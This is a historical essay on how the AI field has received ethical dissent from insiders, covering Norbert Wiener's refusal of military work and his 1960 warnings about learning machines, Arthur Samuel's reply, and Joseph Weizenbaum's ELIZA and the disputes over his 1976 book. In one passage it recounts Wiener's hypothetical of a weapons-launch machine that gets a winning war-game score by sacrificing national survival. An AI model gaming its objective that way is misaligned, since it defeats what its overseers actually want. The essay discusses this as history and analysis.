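# How the AI research community has received ethical dissent from its own insiders

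## What insider dissent is and how its reception can be judged

Since the 1940s, some of the people who built computers and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have objected that part of their field's work was morally wrong or too dangerous. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener publicly refused to do further military work. In 2026 staff resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models. Between those dates, researchers objected to missile defence, autonomous weapons, face recognition and how fast companies were building systems that nobody was sure they could control. Some of these people changed a policy, lost a job, or both.

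### Insiders, outsiders and doubters

An insider is someone who was doing AI or closely related computing research, or working in an organisation that does it, when they objected or shortly before. Ethical dissent is an objection, made in public or inside the organisation, that some AI work is wrong or too dangerous. Saying only that the work will fail is a technical objection, which colleagues can in principle settle by trying to build the system.

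Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, was an outsider with a technical objection. He taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, hired him as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its AI programme (Brey, 2001). In his scathing report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that human thinking relies on three abilities that programs for digital computers lack: awareness at the fringe of attention, a sense of what is essential and what is accidental, and tolerance of ambiguity. He concluded that whole classes of intelligent activity were beyond such programs. He set aside whether robots could love or be conscious, and asked only how far anyone could program a digital computer to play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns. His argument concerns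 what these machines cannot do and does not settle whether anyone ought to build better ones.

MIT and RAND both housed AI research, so working at such a place is not enough to make someone an insider. Dreyfus judged other people's programs but had no part in writing them, and the AI researcher Seymour Papert used this against him. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert wrote that Dreyfus "knows nothing about the technical issues" and added that a machine had beaten him at chess. Colleagues cannot easily accuse someone who wrote the programs of such ignorance, so they have to answer the objection or find another reason to dismiss it.

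Technical doubt can also come from insiders. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, reported in a passage that Dreyfus quotes that researchers had solved only the simplest problems and that the gap to high-quality translation was still enormous. He was giving a disappointed expert's estimate and made no moral complaint. Many real objections are both technical and moral. An engineer may hold that a program for controlling weapons will fail and that people will die when it does. This counts as ethical dissent if the engineer wants the work stopped because of the deaths, and not merely because of the wasted money.

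The latest cases mostly concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Alignment dissent is insiders' objection that companies are building AI faster than anyone can make it safe or keep it under human control. Much of it comes from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

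### Voice, exit and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for how unhappy members of an organisation respond in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. They can leave (exit) or try to change what they object to (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them slow to leave, and it often gives them a reason to speak up.

Suppose a researcher has helped to write a program that summarises medical records. She learns that her company will sell it to an insurer that wants to find expensive patients and drop them. If she writes to her manager, signs a letter with her colleagues or talks to a newspaper, she is using voice, in increasingly public ways. If she resigns, that is exit, and if she publishes her reasons as she leaves, she combines the two. If she likes her team and thinks the company does more good than harm, loyalty may lead her to stay and argue for another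 year, or to stay and keep quiet.

Hirschman thought that exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who leave take their complaints with them and managers may welcome the quiet. Sarder and Fiesler (2022) raise the same worry about developers who turn down job offers on ethical grounds, since the companies with the worst problems then have fewer people willing to fix them. But exit can also hurt an employer. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was to "vote with their feet", because they were scarce. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with that remark. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how quickly the company can replace the person who leaves, and on whether anyone who shares her view stays.

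Hirschman first thought that exit was usually no burden unless loyalty got in the way, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. The wave of American protest in 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, changed his mind about voice. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he conceded that people do not always experience voice as a burden, and that exit can bring losses unrelated to loyalty. AI staff who leave may lose company shares, a work visa or access to unreleased models. Belfield notes that technology companies widely use non-disclosure agreements, which stop people from revealing what they know even after they have left. Non-disparagement agreements go further and forbid present or former employees to criticise the company at all.

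Hirschman never formally worked out how these costs determine the organisation's response. His terms describe what the dissenter does, so judging the response requires separate measures.

### What happened to the person, and what happened to the demand

Reception is what peers, employers, professional bodies and funders said and did in response to the dissent. The outcome for the dissenter is easy to confuse with the outcome for their demand. A dissenter is marginalized if they lose a post, funding, standing or a hearing in the field after dissenting. A demand has influence if it leads to a traceable change in a decision, rule, budget or research agenda in the direction the dissenter wanted.

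The sociologist William Gamson used a similar pair of questions in a 1975 study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) explains that Gamson asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman, and whether the people it spoke for gained anything new. The combined answers gave four possible outcomes, which he called full response, preemption, co-optation and collapse. For a single dissenter, keeping their job and standing can take the place of acceptance. The researcher who objects to the insurance contract could face any of the four outcomes.

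| | The company drops the contract | The company keeps the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **She keeps her post and standing** | Full response: managers agree with her and cancel the sale | Co-optation: managers give her a seat on an ethics committee and deliver the program |
| **She loses them** | Preemption: managers dismiss her, then cancel the sale when a newspaper takes up the story | Collapse: managers dismiss her and deliver the program |

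Some dissenters have suffered personal loss and still achieved a degree of success. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI resource* reviews six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public, and reports some change at the company in every one. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept the product on sale and later updated some of its safety features. Google pushed out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and the initiative credits her case with helping to create the company's responsible AI unit. However, "some change" is a weak test of success, because a new filter or office may be much less than the dissenter wanted, or something different.

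Co-optation overlaps with agreement without compliance, where an institution accepts a criticism in words but continues the conduct. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe how critics labeled technology companies' ethics initiatives "ethics washing" and "ethics theater", and suspected the companies of taming ethics to protect their reputations. A statement of principles therefore proves little by itself, and later contracts, budgets and product decisions are better evidence of whether an institution has acted on a criticism.

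Timing alone does not show that an organization punished dissent or acted on it. Retaliation is a penalty imposed because someone dissented, and a dismissal in the week after a critical memo may have had another cause. Linking the two requires further evidence, such as an internal message, a court finding or an admission. The same standard applies when a company appears to act on dissent. A company that cancels a project a month after a staff letter may have done so because the project was losing money.

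### Four audiences

Dissenters face four audiences, each with something different to lose. Peers are best placed to check the facts, but an objection to the work is also a judgement on the people who continue it and on the field, whose reputation brings them students and grants.

Employers need to protect their contracts and public image and to keep their staff. Professional bodies, the societies that publish journals and codes of conduct, answer to members who disagree with one another, so they have a reason to prefer general principles to a ruling on one employer.

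Funders may be ministries, armed forces or investors. They pay for a result and may never meet the person who objects to it. They also have different powers from workers. Investors can vote on shareholder resolutions, replace a board, sell their holdings or sue, as the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* explains, while workers help design the system directly and can put pressure on managers.

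Dissent that persuades one audience may not persuade another. Belfield treats the American argument over military AI as a contest among employees, managers and the government, all of whom must consent to closer collaboration. Managers and officials seem to have thought that only they had to agree, and the staff protests caught them unprepared.

### Eight features to compare

Eight features of a case could plausibly affect how it ends: the dissenter's standing in the field, their dependence on their employer, whether they act alone or with others, the size of their demand, its cost to the funder, how far others can check the evidence, allies outside the field, and timing.

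Standing means reputation and access to people who make decisions. It has to be measured before the objection, because objecting may raise or ruin it. Dependence covers salary, legal status, contracts and the chance of similar work elsewhere. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) found that personal insecurity and company incentives limited what software engineers could do about their ethical concerns, and that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them. The study's 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees came from five continents and included people outside the technology industry, so the difficulty is not limited to a few large AI companies.

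Employers also depend on their AI workers. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), written after Gebru's dismissal, relays a proposal that AI workers form unions, on the grounds that their skills are hard to replace. Belfield surveyed activism in the field from 2013 to 2019 and attributed its successes to this scarcity of talent and to a coherent shared culture. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) repeats both factors. But Belfield expected universities to train many more specialists, easing the scarcity, and thought that a larger community might be less cohesive.

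Acting together spreads the risk among dissenters and makes them harder to dismiss. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) catalogues 150 collective actions by technology workers. But not everyone who takes part necessarily benefits. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment. Belfield records that the strike helped end the rule that sent such complaints to private arbitration, but only for full-time workers.

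Dissenters' demands range from adding a warning label to closing a laboratory. Larger demands often cost the funder more, but a narrow one, such as cancelling a single contract, may also cost a great deal. Gamson found that groups with one demand did better than groups with several. Later researchers reanalyzed his data with more advanced statistical methods, and Giugni reports that success was associated with specific, limited goals, more alliances, and not trying to displace the opponent.

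Checkable evidence is evidence that a sceptical colleague can test without trusting the dissenter. For example, researchers can measure how often a program misclassifies people from different groups. They had no comparable figures on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons that nobody had yet deployed, and Belfield thought this weakened the case for a ban. Outside allies include journalists, unions, campaign groups and legislators, who can make a complaint harder to ignore. As for timing, Belfield draws on research about expert communities to suggest that they are most persuasive early on, while the terms of a debate are still open.

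Gamson's critics give reason to treat all eight features with caution. The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same 53 groups and concluded that broad national crises had mattered, while the groups' organisation and tactics had made no difference. Giugni reports that others objected that one group's success may have depended on another's, and that 53 groups were too few. There are only nine AI cases from Wiener to 2026, and the later dissenters had often read about the earlier ones. No statistical test could separate the effects of eight features using so few, connected cases. A comparison can still find pairs of cases that were alike in most respects but ended differently, and look for direct evidence of why.

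### The people who leave no record

The most serious limit is that the known cases are not a representative sample, because most people who have qualms about their work never become known cases. Researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo drew on a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), most would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position.

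Those who do object may do so out of public view. One employee of a frontier AI company told the campaigners behind *Call on AI Companies* that using the official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The press seldom reports a duller assignment or a missed promotion. Quitting silently may be common too. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Hardly any of them are known by name. People who refused the job in the first place, a group Sarder and Fiesler discuss, do not appear even in personnel files.

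Unreported cases could bias the picture in either direction. Famous dissenters and dramatic punishments attract reporters, so the public record probably overstates how common both are. It also omits cases in which a manager heard an objection informally, agreed and dropped the project, which may be the most complete success a dissenter can have. Counting the known cases therefore cannot show how likely an AI researcher who speaks up is to be punished or to prevail.

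## Norbert Wiener's refusal of military work and his warnings about automation, 1947–1964

### From anti-aircraft guns to cybernetics

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was already an eminent mathematician when he began to object to how others might use his work. He earned a Harvard doctorate at eighteen, joined MIT in 1919 and taught there until 1960. The chronology in MIT Libraries' *Norbert Wiener papers* (2021) shows that in 1940 he became chief consultant on computing aids to the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which organised American scientists' war research.

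Wiener's main wartime project concerned anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a radar-guided system to predict that position and steer the gun by feedback, measuring the gap between its actual and desired positions and moving it to close the gap. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman write in *Reintroducing Wiener*, published in Technology and Society, that the device never saw combat. According to The New York Review of Books, a rival system from Bell was good enough once shells with proximity fuses became available in 1944.

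The theory outlasted the device. In a 1942 report, which officials soon classified, Wiener treated control as a form of communication and measured information by the probability of a message. He then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to connect feedback in machines to feedback in the nervous system. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) gave its name to the combined study of control and communication in animals and machines.

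Wiener counts as an insider because he worked on computing and automatic control, from which AI grew, although the field took that name only in the mid-1950s. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation consulted him as an "expert on computers" about whether translation could be treated as code-breaking (Weaver and Wiener, 1947). By 1960, when Wiener published his main warning about learning machines, he had moved to other work and was more like a founder who had left.

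### The letter of 1947

An engineer working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of an out-of-print paper Wiener had written for the NDRC. The historian Triclot, in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, says the engineer worked for Boeing. The *Atlantic Monthly* published Wiener's reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*.

Wiener refused to send the paper. He acknowledged that scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously sought it, but thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was not always innocent. He believed that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He also objected to guided missiles in particular because he thought they could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would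 not protect Americans.

Wiener knew that he was restricting science while complaining that the military restricted it. He wrote that wartime secrecy, if it continued in peacetime, would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He answered that scientists should set the limits themselves: "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

Wiener asked for little in practice. He withheld one old paper, said he did not expect to publish future work that "irresponsible militarists" could misuse, and circulated the letter so that other scientists could make up their own minds. He did not call on the government to cancel its missiles or on colleagues to strike. He conceded that the engineer could get the paper from the government with enough effort, so his refusal was symbolic.

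Many of the known replies were friendly. The *Atlantic*'s editor called Wiener's indignation typical of many American scientists who had served in the war, and MIT Libraries report that this and similar articles brought him letters of support from scientists and laymen. On the arms race, Triclot places him close to the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the atomic bomb project.

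*Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), published in the socialist paper *Labor Action*, praised Wiener as "an honest and courageous man". A week later Fenwick conceded that Wiener's position was of limited use, and that people with lower moral standards but more consistent logic had successfully attacked it. A refusal that everyone can get around delays a missile project slightly but doesn't change the decision to build it.

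Wiener considered destroying or withholding his work, according to Triclot, but decided that others would soon reach the same results and might care less about the consequences. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his 1956 autobiography, in which he describes moving from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity". In 1949 he published a book on extrapolating time series, with engineering applications, that anyone could read, including missile engineers.

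### What the refusal cost him

The archival record mostly suggests that Wiener chose to withdraw and was not shut out by the military and his colleagues. According to MIT Technology Review, his opposition to military influence estranged him from many colleagues and from developments in automation and computing, but this estrangement does not show that he was excluded.

According to MIT Libraries, Wiener consistently refused in his letters to do any work that the military might use. Triclot adds that computing research depended mostly on money from military or military-related agencies, and that Wiener chose to leave it for work such as intelligent prostheses for disabled people. Refusing this money closed much of the field to him without any official having to cut off his grants.

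The dates are also evidence against retaliation. Wiener and Rosenblueth's five-year Rockefeller Foundation grant, which let them work alternately in Mexico and at MIT, began in 1946, before the letter appeared. *Wiener’s Letter to Professor Kosambi*, sent to a colleague in Bombay on 4 January 1947, mentions that he was already branching out into physiology. Weaver's query about translation, which Wiener answered that April, shows that a major civilian funder still valued his advice on computers after the *Atlantic* letter. He later taught summer courses with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and in 1959 MIT made him an Institute Professor, a rank it reserves for its most distinguished faculty.

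Few people could have refused military work with so little harm to their careers. Wiener had a professorship, an international reputation and civilian funding, whereas the engineer who wrote to him would probably have had to give up his job to do the same.

### From missiles to factories

Wiener also worried about the automatic factory. In a passage from *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he explained that a fast computer could run a plant if its inputs were thermometers and photoelectric cells and its outputs were motors, rather than numbers. In 1950 he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". Conway and Siegelman note that people at the time thought this was exaggerated.

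Wiener corresponded for several years with Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, and the two considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change. Triclot reports that the plan came to nothing. In 1949 the editor of *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an essay on the machine age but turned down two drafts, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. The editor wanted to combine them, and Wiener declined. The second draft already contained an idea he developed in 1960, that machines will do what people ask for, which may not be what they should have asked for.

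### Why a fast machine needs the right purpose

Wiener set out the full argument in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He disputed the common reassurance that a machine produces only what people have put into it, so they can always step in and change what it does.

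Wiener began with learning machines. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. It ended up with a strategy its programmer had not chosen, although the programmer had decided which factors it could consider.

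Wiener allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but he argued that they can prevent harm only if they notice the problem, understand it and act before the damage is done. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, even with perfect brakes. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. People might likewise have an off switch but not know when to use it.

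Wiener warned that if people cannot correct a machine in time, the outcome depends on the instructions they gave it beforehand. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. A graver example was a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score by sacrificing national survival.

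Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to intervene, they must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. This is an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem.

The argument has gaps. The bottle factory is a poor example of the danger of speed, since an owner who counts his stock has months to notice the problem. The weapons case is stronger, because nobody can undo a launch or rehearse a real war. Wiener also gave no method for checking a purpose and said little about testing machines first or deliberately slowing them down, so even a reader who accepted every step would not have known what to do.

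### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that served as Wiener's main example, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 with an article titled as a refutation. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that to think otherwise was to believe in magic or to treat human will as an illusion.

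Samuel was right that every move his program made followed from its code and its record of play, but he probably could not foresee those moves, since the program beat him at checkers. His argument also does not address Wiener's point about time, because Wiener had already granted that people might work out afterwards why a machine acted as it did.

Accepting that a machine can have "subsidiary intentions" concedes a good deal to Wiener, because a machine can then cause harm by doing what it was told, without any will of its own. Suppose a program told to maximise bottle production works out that it should buy all the glass in the district. That aim follows from the owner's instruction, but the owner never considered it and would have forbidden it. The magic in the fables Wiener liked also does harm by granting wishes literally.

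Samuel's objection has more force against the paper's comparison of intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer, but the slaves had wishes of their own, and he never explained where a machine would get such wishes. His argument about speed and badly chosen purposes does not need the comparison and is better without it.

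Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel had some grounds for doubting Wiener's forecasts. In 1952 Wiener had expected computers to remain severely limited, and the automatic factory was still not fully realised in 1981. But Wiener's central claim applied only to learning machines that act faster than people can follow and whose actions nobody can reverse, and the computers of 1981 were hardly a test of it.

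Samuel's remark about paranoia also shows how a colleague could dismiss an insider. Nobody could plausibly accuse Wiener of technical ignorance, the way Papert accused Dreyfus, so Samuel pointed to his state of mind.

### Honours, little effect and a late revival

Wiener remained respected until his death. President Johnson gave him the National Medal of Science in 1964, and he died in Stockholm that March. In an interview that year, held by the National Library of Medicine, he still warned that if people proved less intelligent than their machines, the result would be suicide, not murder by machine.

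His demands fared much worse. The United States went on building guided missiles, the council with Reuther never met, and there is no sign that the 1960 paper changed any rule or budget. Gamson's term for acceptance without gains, co-optation, fits Wiener badly because he joined no military committee and kept up his criticism. He was respected, but the people in charge could ignore him because other scientists were willing to do the work.

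Interest in Wiener's warnings revived decades later among people worried about losing control of AI. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses surprise at the paper's "strong overlap" with the forum's discussions of AI risk. That surprise suggests that members had reached similar conclusions without Wiener. Freethink, which is sceptical of his prophecies, has "no doubt" that his concerns influenced today's, but offers no evidence of the link. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's debt is clearer, since he used Wiener's phrase "The Purpose Put into the Machine" as the title of a 2019 essay. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who mocks visions of AI catastrophe, also cites Wiener with approval, for the view that the danger comes from what people make of the machine.

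## Joseph Weizenbaum and the AI researchers of the 1970s

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computer scientist at MIT, went further than Wiener, who withheld his own work but left other scientists to make up their minds. Weizenbaum told his colleagues that some of their research was wrong and that they should give it up. He had fled Nazi Germany with his parents in 1936, and he wrote early banking software for General Electric before MIT hired him in the 1960s. There he built ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, and people's reactions to it turned him against much of his own field.

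### ELIZA and the people who talked to it

Weizenbaum released ELIZA in 1966. The program held typed conversations in English by searching the user's text for keywords, with rules attached to each. One rule split the sentence around the keyword, and another built a reply from the pieces, changing "my" to "your" where necessary. If someone typed "I am worried about my brother", the rules for "I am" could produce "How long have you been worried about your brother?" When the program found no keyword, it used a stock remark such as "Please go on".

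The rules were in a script, separate from the program that applied them, so Weizenbaum could give ELIZA a new role by writing a new script. His best-known script imitated psychotherapists who followed Carl Rogers and often repeated patients' remarks back to them. Such a therapist can ask about a patient's brother without knowing anything about him, which made the program's lack of knowledge hard to notice.

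Weizenbaum expected ELIZA to dazzle people without fooling them, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* But his secretary, who had watched him build it, began trying it and soon asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some of his colleagues and the astronomer Carl Sagan predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum was disturbed. He thought people who credited computers with feelings and understanding would come to trust a machine's decisions over their own judgement.

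The evidence for this was mostly anecdotal. In *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged badly"), the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) objects that Weizenbaum never backed up his claim that brief contact with a simple program could induce delusions in normal people. Sarasin also finds Weizenbaum's surprise slightly feigned, since he had designed the program to pass for a therapist and had lent it a professor's authority. The secretary's request for privacy is ambiguous too, since people also want privacy when they write a diary, without thinking that the diary understands them.

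### Tasks that call for wisdom

Weizenbaum set out his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which argues that people should keep some tasks from computers even if computers can do them. The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, condensed the book into three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
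2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they have to ignore any experience that nobody can describe in a language.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with the people who have them.

On this reading, the conclusion depends on what computers cannot do, so a better computer might overturn it. Weizenbaum himself wrote that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence in certain human affairs, because people learn from growing up as human beings and a computer must learn in some other way. He concluded that, since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

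Weizenbaum had another argument, which would apply even to a machine that did its job well. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he opposed psychotherapy by computer even if it seemed to cure people, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. Many surgeons, he wrote, spend years seeing patients as things to cut and sew, and end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. He granted that a surgeon needs some of this distance while operating. He also pointed out that lobotomy "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses.

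The lobotomy comparison shows that a cure can do too much harm to be acceptable, but it does not show that computer therapy does such harm. Doctors could observe what lobotomy did to people, whereas Weizenbaum was guessing how a program would affect people's idea of themselves.

Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce two sorts of project. He considered one sort an attack on life itself, or a substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". The other had side effects that nobody could reverse or entirely foresee. His examples included speech recognition, which its chief sponsor, the Defense Department, saw as a step towards an automated battlefield. He believed that governments would also use it to listen in on people. He did not condemn AI as a whole, and he spoke well of programs in mathematics and chemistry, which had strong theories for a program to work from.

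Weizenbaum thought computers had already done political harm by arriving just in time to prop up American institutions that might otherwise have had to change or collapse.

### What the reviewers objected to

The replies came quickly, many over the computer network that linked the laboratories. The most hostile was John McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book*. McCarthy ran Stanford's AI laboratory and had organised the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. By mid-April 1976 Weizenbaum had answered him point by point. That November the laboratory issued McCarthy's review with reviews by Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, according to a catalogue record of the *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports*. Buchanan and Lederberg had worked together on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules.

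Hobbyists could also read McCarthy's opinion in *Creative Computing*, and physicists could read it in *Physics Today*. The physicist Daniel Greenberger (1977) protested in *Book-review complaint* that choosing McCarthy to review the book was "letting the wolf tend the sheep", because the book severely criticised McCarthy's own work.

Nearly all the reviewers disliked how Weizenbaum wrote about his colleagues. Benjamin Kuipers, writing in the newsletter of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, thought harsh accusations against AI researchers obscured some important concerns. Buchanan complained of backbiting. In the version of his review he first sent to the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) accused Weizenbaum of bludgeoning colleagues with selected quotations from 20 years earlier. Weizenbaum told McCarthy that he called very few people bad, giving Hitler and Himmler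 as examples, and that he wanted his colleagues' dangerous views discussed and not suppressed. This answered the charge that he was condemning people, but he did not defend his use of old quotations. In April Weizenbaum asked Lederberg whether he meant to keep the remarks about 20 years, and the revised review still contains them.

Lederberg did give way on another sentence. He had written that people who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices" that may follow when they neglect their moral responsibility, harsh words for Weizenbaum, a refugee from Nazi Germany. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he replaced the sentence with a warning that giving up this responsibility could bring about another holocaust. Lederberg (1976) told Buchanan in a message that he had changed only one sentence, after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended meaning. The revised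 review also has a new paragraph on psychotherapy.

McCarthy questioned Weizenbaum's motives as well as his manners. He traced the book to a "new left" ideology and warned readers that a struggle over appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, so nobody could call him technically ignorant. McCarthy instead found another reason not to trust him, as Samuel had with Wiener. Weizenbaum replied that McCarthy was using "new left" the way people had used "pinko" and "commie" not long before, and called the story about appointments "bizarre and absurd".

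Weizenbaum was more accurate than McCarthy about what the book said. McCarthy attributed to him the claims that computers could not be made to reason as powerfully as people, and that researchers should give up on any problem they had not solved in twenty years. Weizenbaum quoted passages that said nearly the opposite. McCarthy also wrote that Weizenbaum had accused the Defense Department of funding speech recognition to tap telephones. Weizenbaum replied that the tapping was his own prediction of how the technology would be used, and cited a newspaper report that the National Security Agency already used computers to sort intercepted cables and telexes. The correction is fair, although he still feared much the same thing.

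How Weizenbaum came to quote an internal memo anonymously remained unresolved. After McCarthy objected to the anonymous quotation, Weizenbaum said the memo's author had let him use it on condition that he give no name. McCarthy then wrote to the author, Edward Fredkin, recalling that Fredkin had told him Weizenbaum simply announced that he would quote the memo without attribution.

Other factual complaints went unanswered. Lederberg thought Weizenbaum oversimplified in blaming the mechanical cotton-picker for the migration of black Americans to the cities, and that he treated speculation about the two halves of the brain as settled. Weizenbaum had written a reply to the first version of Lederberg's review, but withdrew it after the review changed.

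McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed most about what counts as knowledge. When McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to name a way to knowledge besides science, Weizenbaum asked whether science was how McCarthy knew who his father was. The example shows that people rely on many beliefs they have never tested, but it is awkward for Weizenbaum because scientists can test paternity.

### Who decides what is off limits

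Buchanan made the most searching objections to the moral claim. He pointed out that treating people as less than whole persons is sometimes good, as when an election counts anonymous votes. He also argued that almost any research worth applying has unforeseeable side effects, so a ban on research with such effects would cover energy, communication and transport as well as AI. Weizenbaum said he was not imposing his own criteria and only wanted scientists to refuse when an inner voice told them something was wrong. Buchanan answered that nobody else can know what a scientist's conscience says, so hearing that the scientist has consulted it offers little reassurance.

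Buchanan was more troubled by a passage in which Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to halt dangerous research. If scientists give no reasons, Buchanan wrote, voters and legislators cannot make informed decisions. He preferred the approach of Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), which would divide tasks between people and computers according to what properly belongs to each. For Buchanan this meant building programs that could show their reasoning, so that a manager could take responsibility for the result. That is a good answer to Weizenbaum's worry about programs nobody understands, but it does less for a patient in computer therapy, who might understand every rule in the script and still have no person to talk to.

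Lederberg doubted that anyone could tell in advance which inventions were dangerous. Speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. On therapy, he wanted to know whether users were really confused or knew that they were talking to themselves and found it useful. He also asked whether anyone could show that it helped. Sarasin quotes a different objection from the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who argued in 1980 that the dangers lay in the world's power structures, not in the technology, and that appeals to scientists' consciences were therefore a distraction.

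Weizenbaum was invited to answer Buchanan in the Stanford memo but never did. In messages they exchanged that September (Weizenbaum and Buchanan, 1976), he said that he did not find the review offensive and that it deserved considerable thought, but that he would not have time for it. He had already replied to McCarthy, whose review made him angry. As a result, he corrected the misreadings but left open the hardest question about his proposal, which was how a field could tell a project it should renounce from one that was merely risky.

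### Ten men at Villa Serbelloni

In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) uses archival papers to complicate historians' frequent portrayal of this quarrel as one dissenter against a united field. (The "artificial intelligentsia" was Weizenbaum's mocking name for the AI elite.) The papers come from a meeting at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972, four years before Weizenbaum's book, where ten men discussed what machine intelligence might do to society.

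Donald Michie, who headed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, organised the meeting with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. McCarthy attended, as did Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric also came. Taylor had spent five years at the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. Powell lists McCarthy under MIT, but McCarthy had left for Stanford in 1962.

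The tenth man, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland, and Michie invited him as a "lay assessor". Nobody came from philosophy or the social sciences. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended. He insisted she was a genuine member of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives. Olson thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

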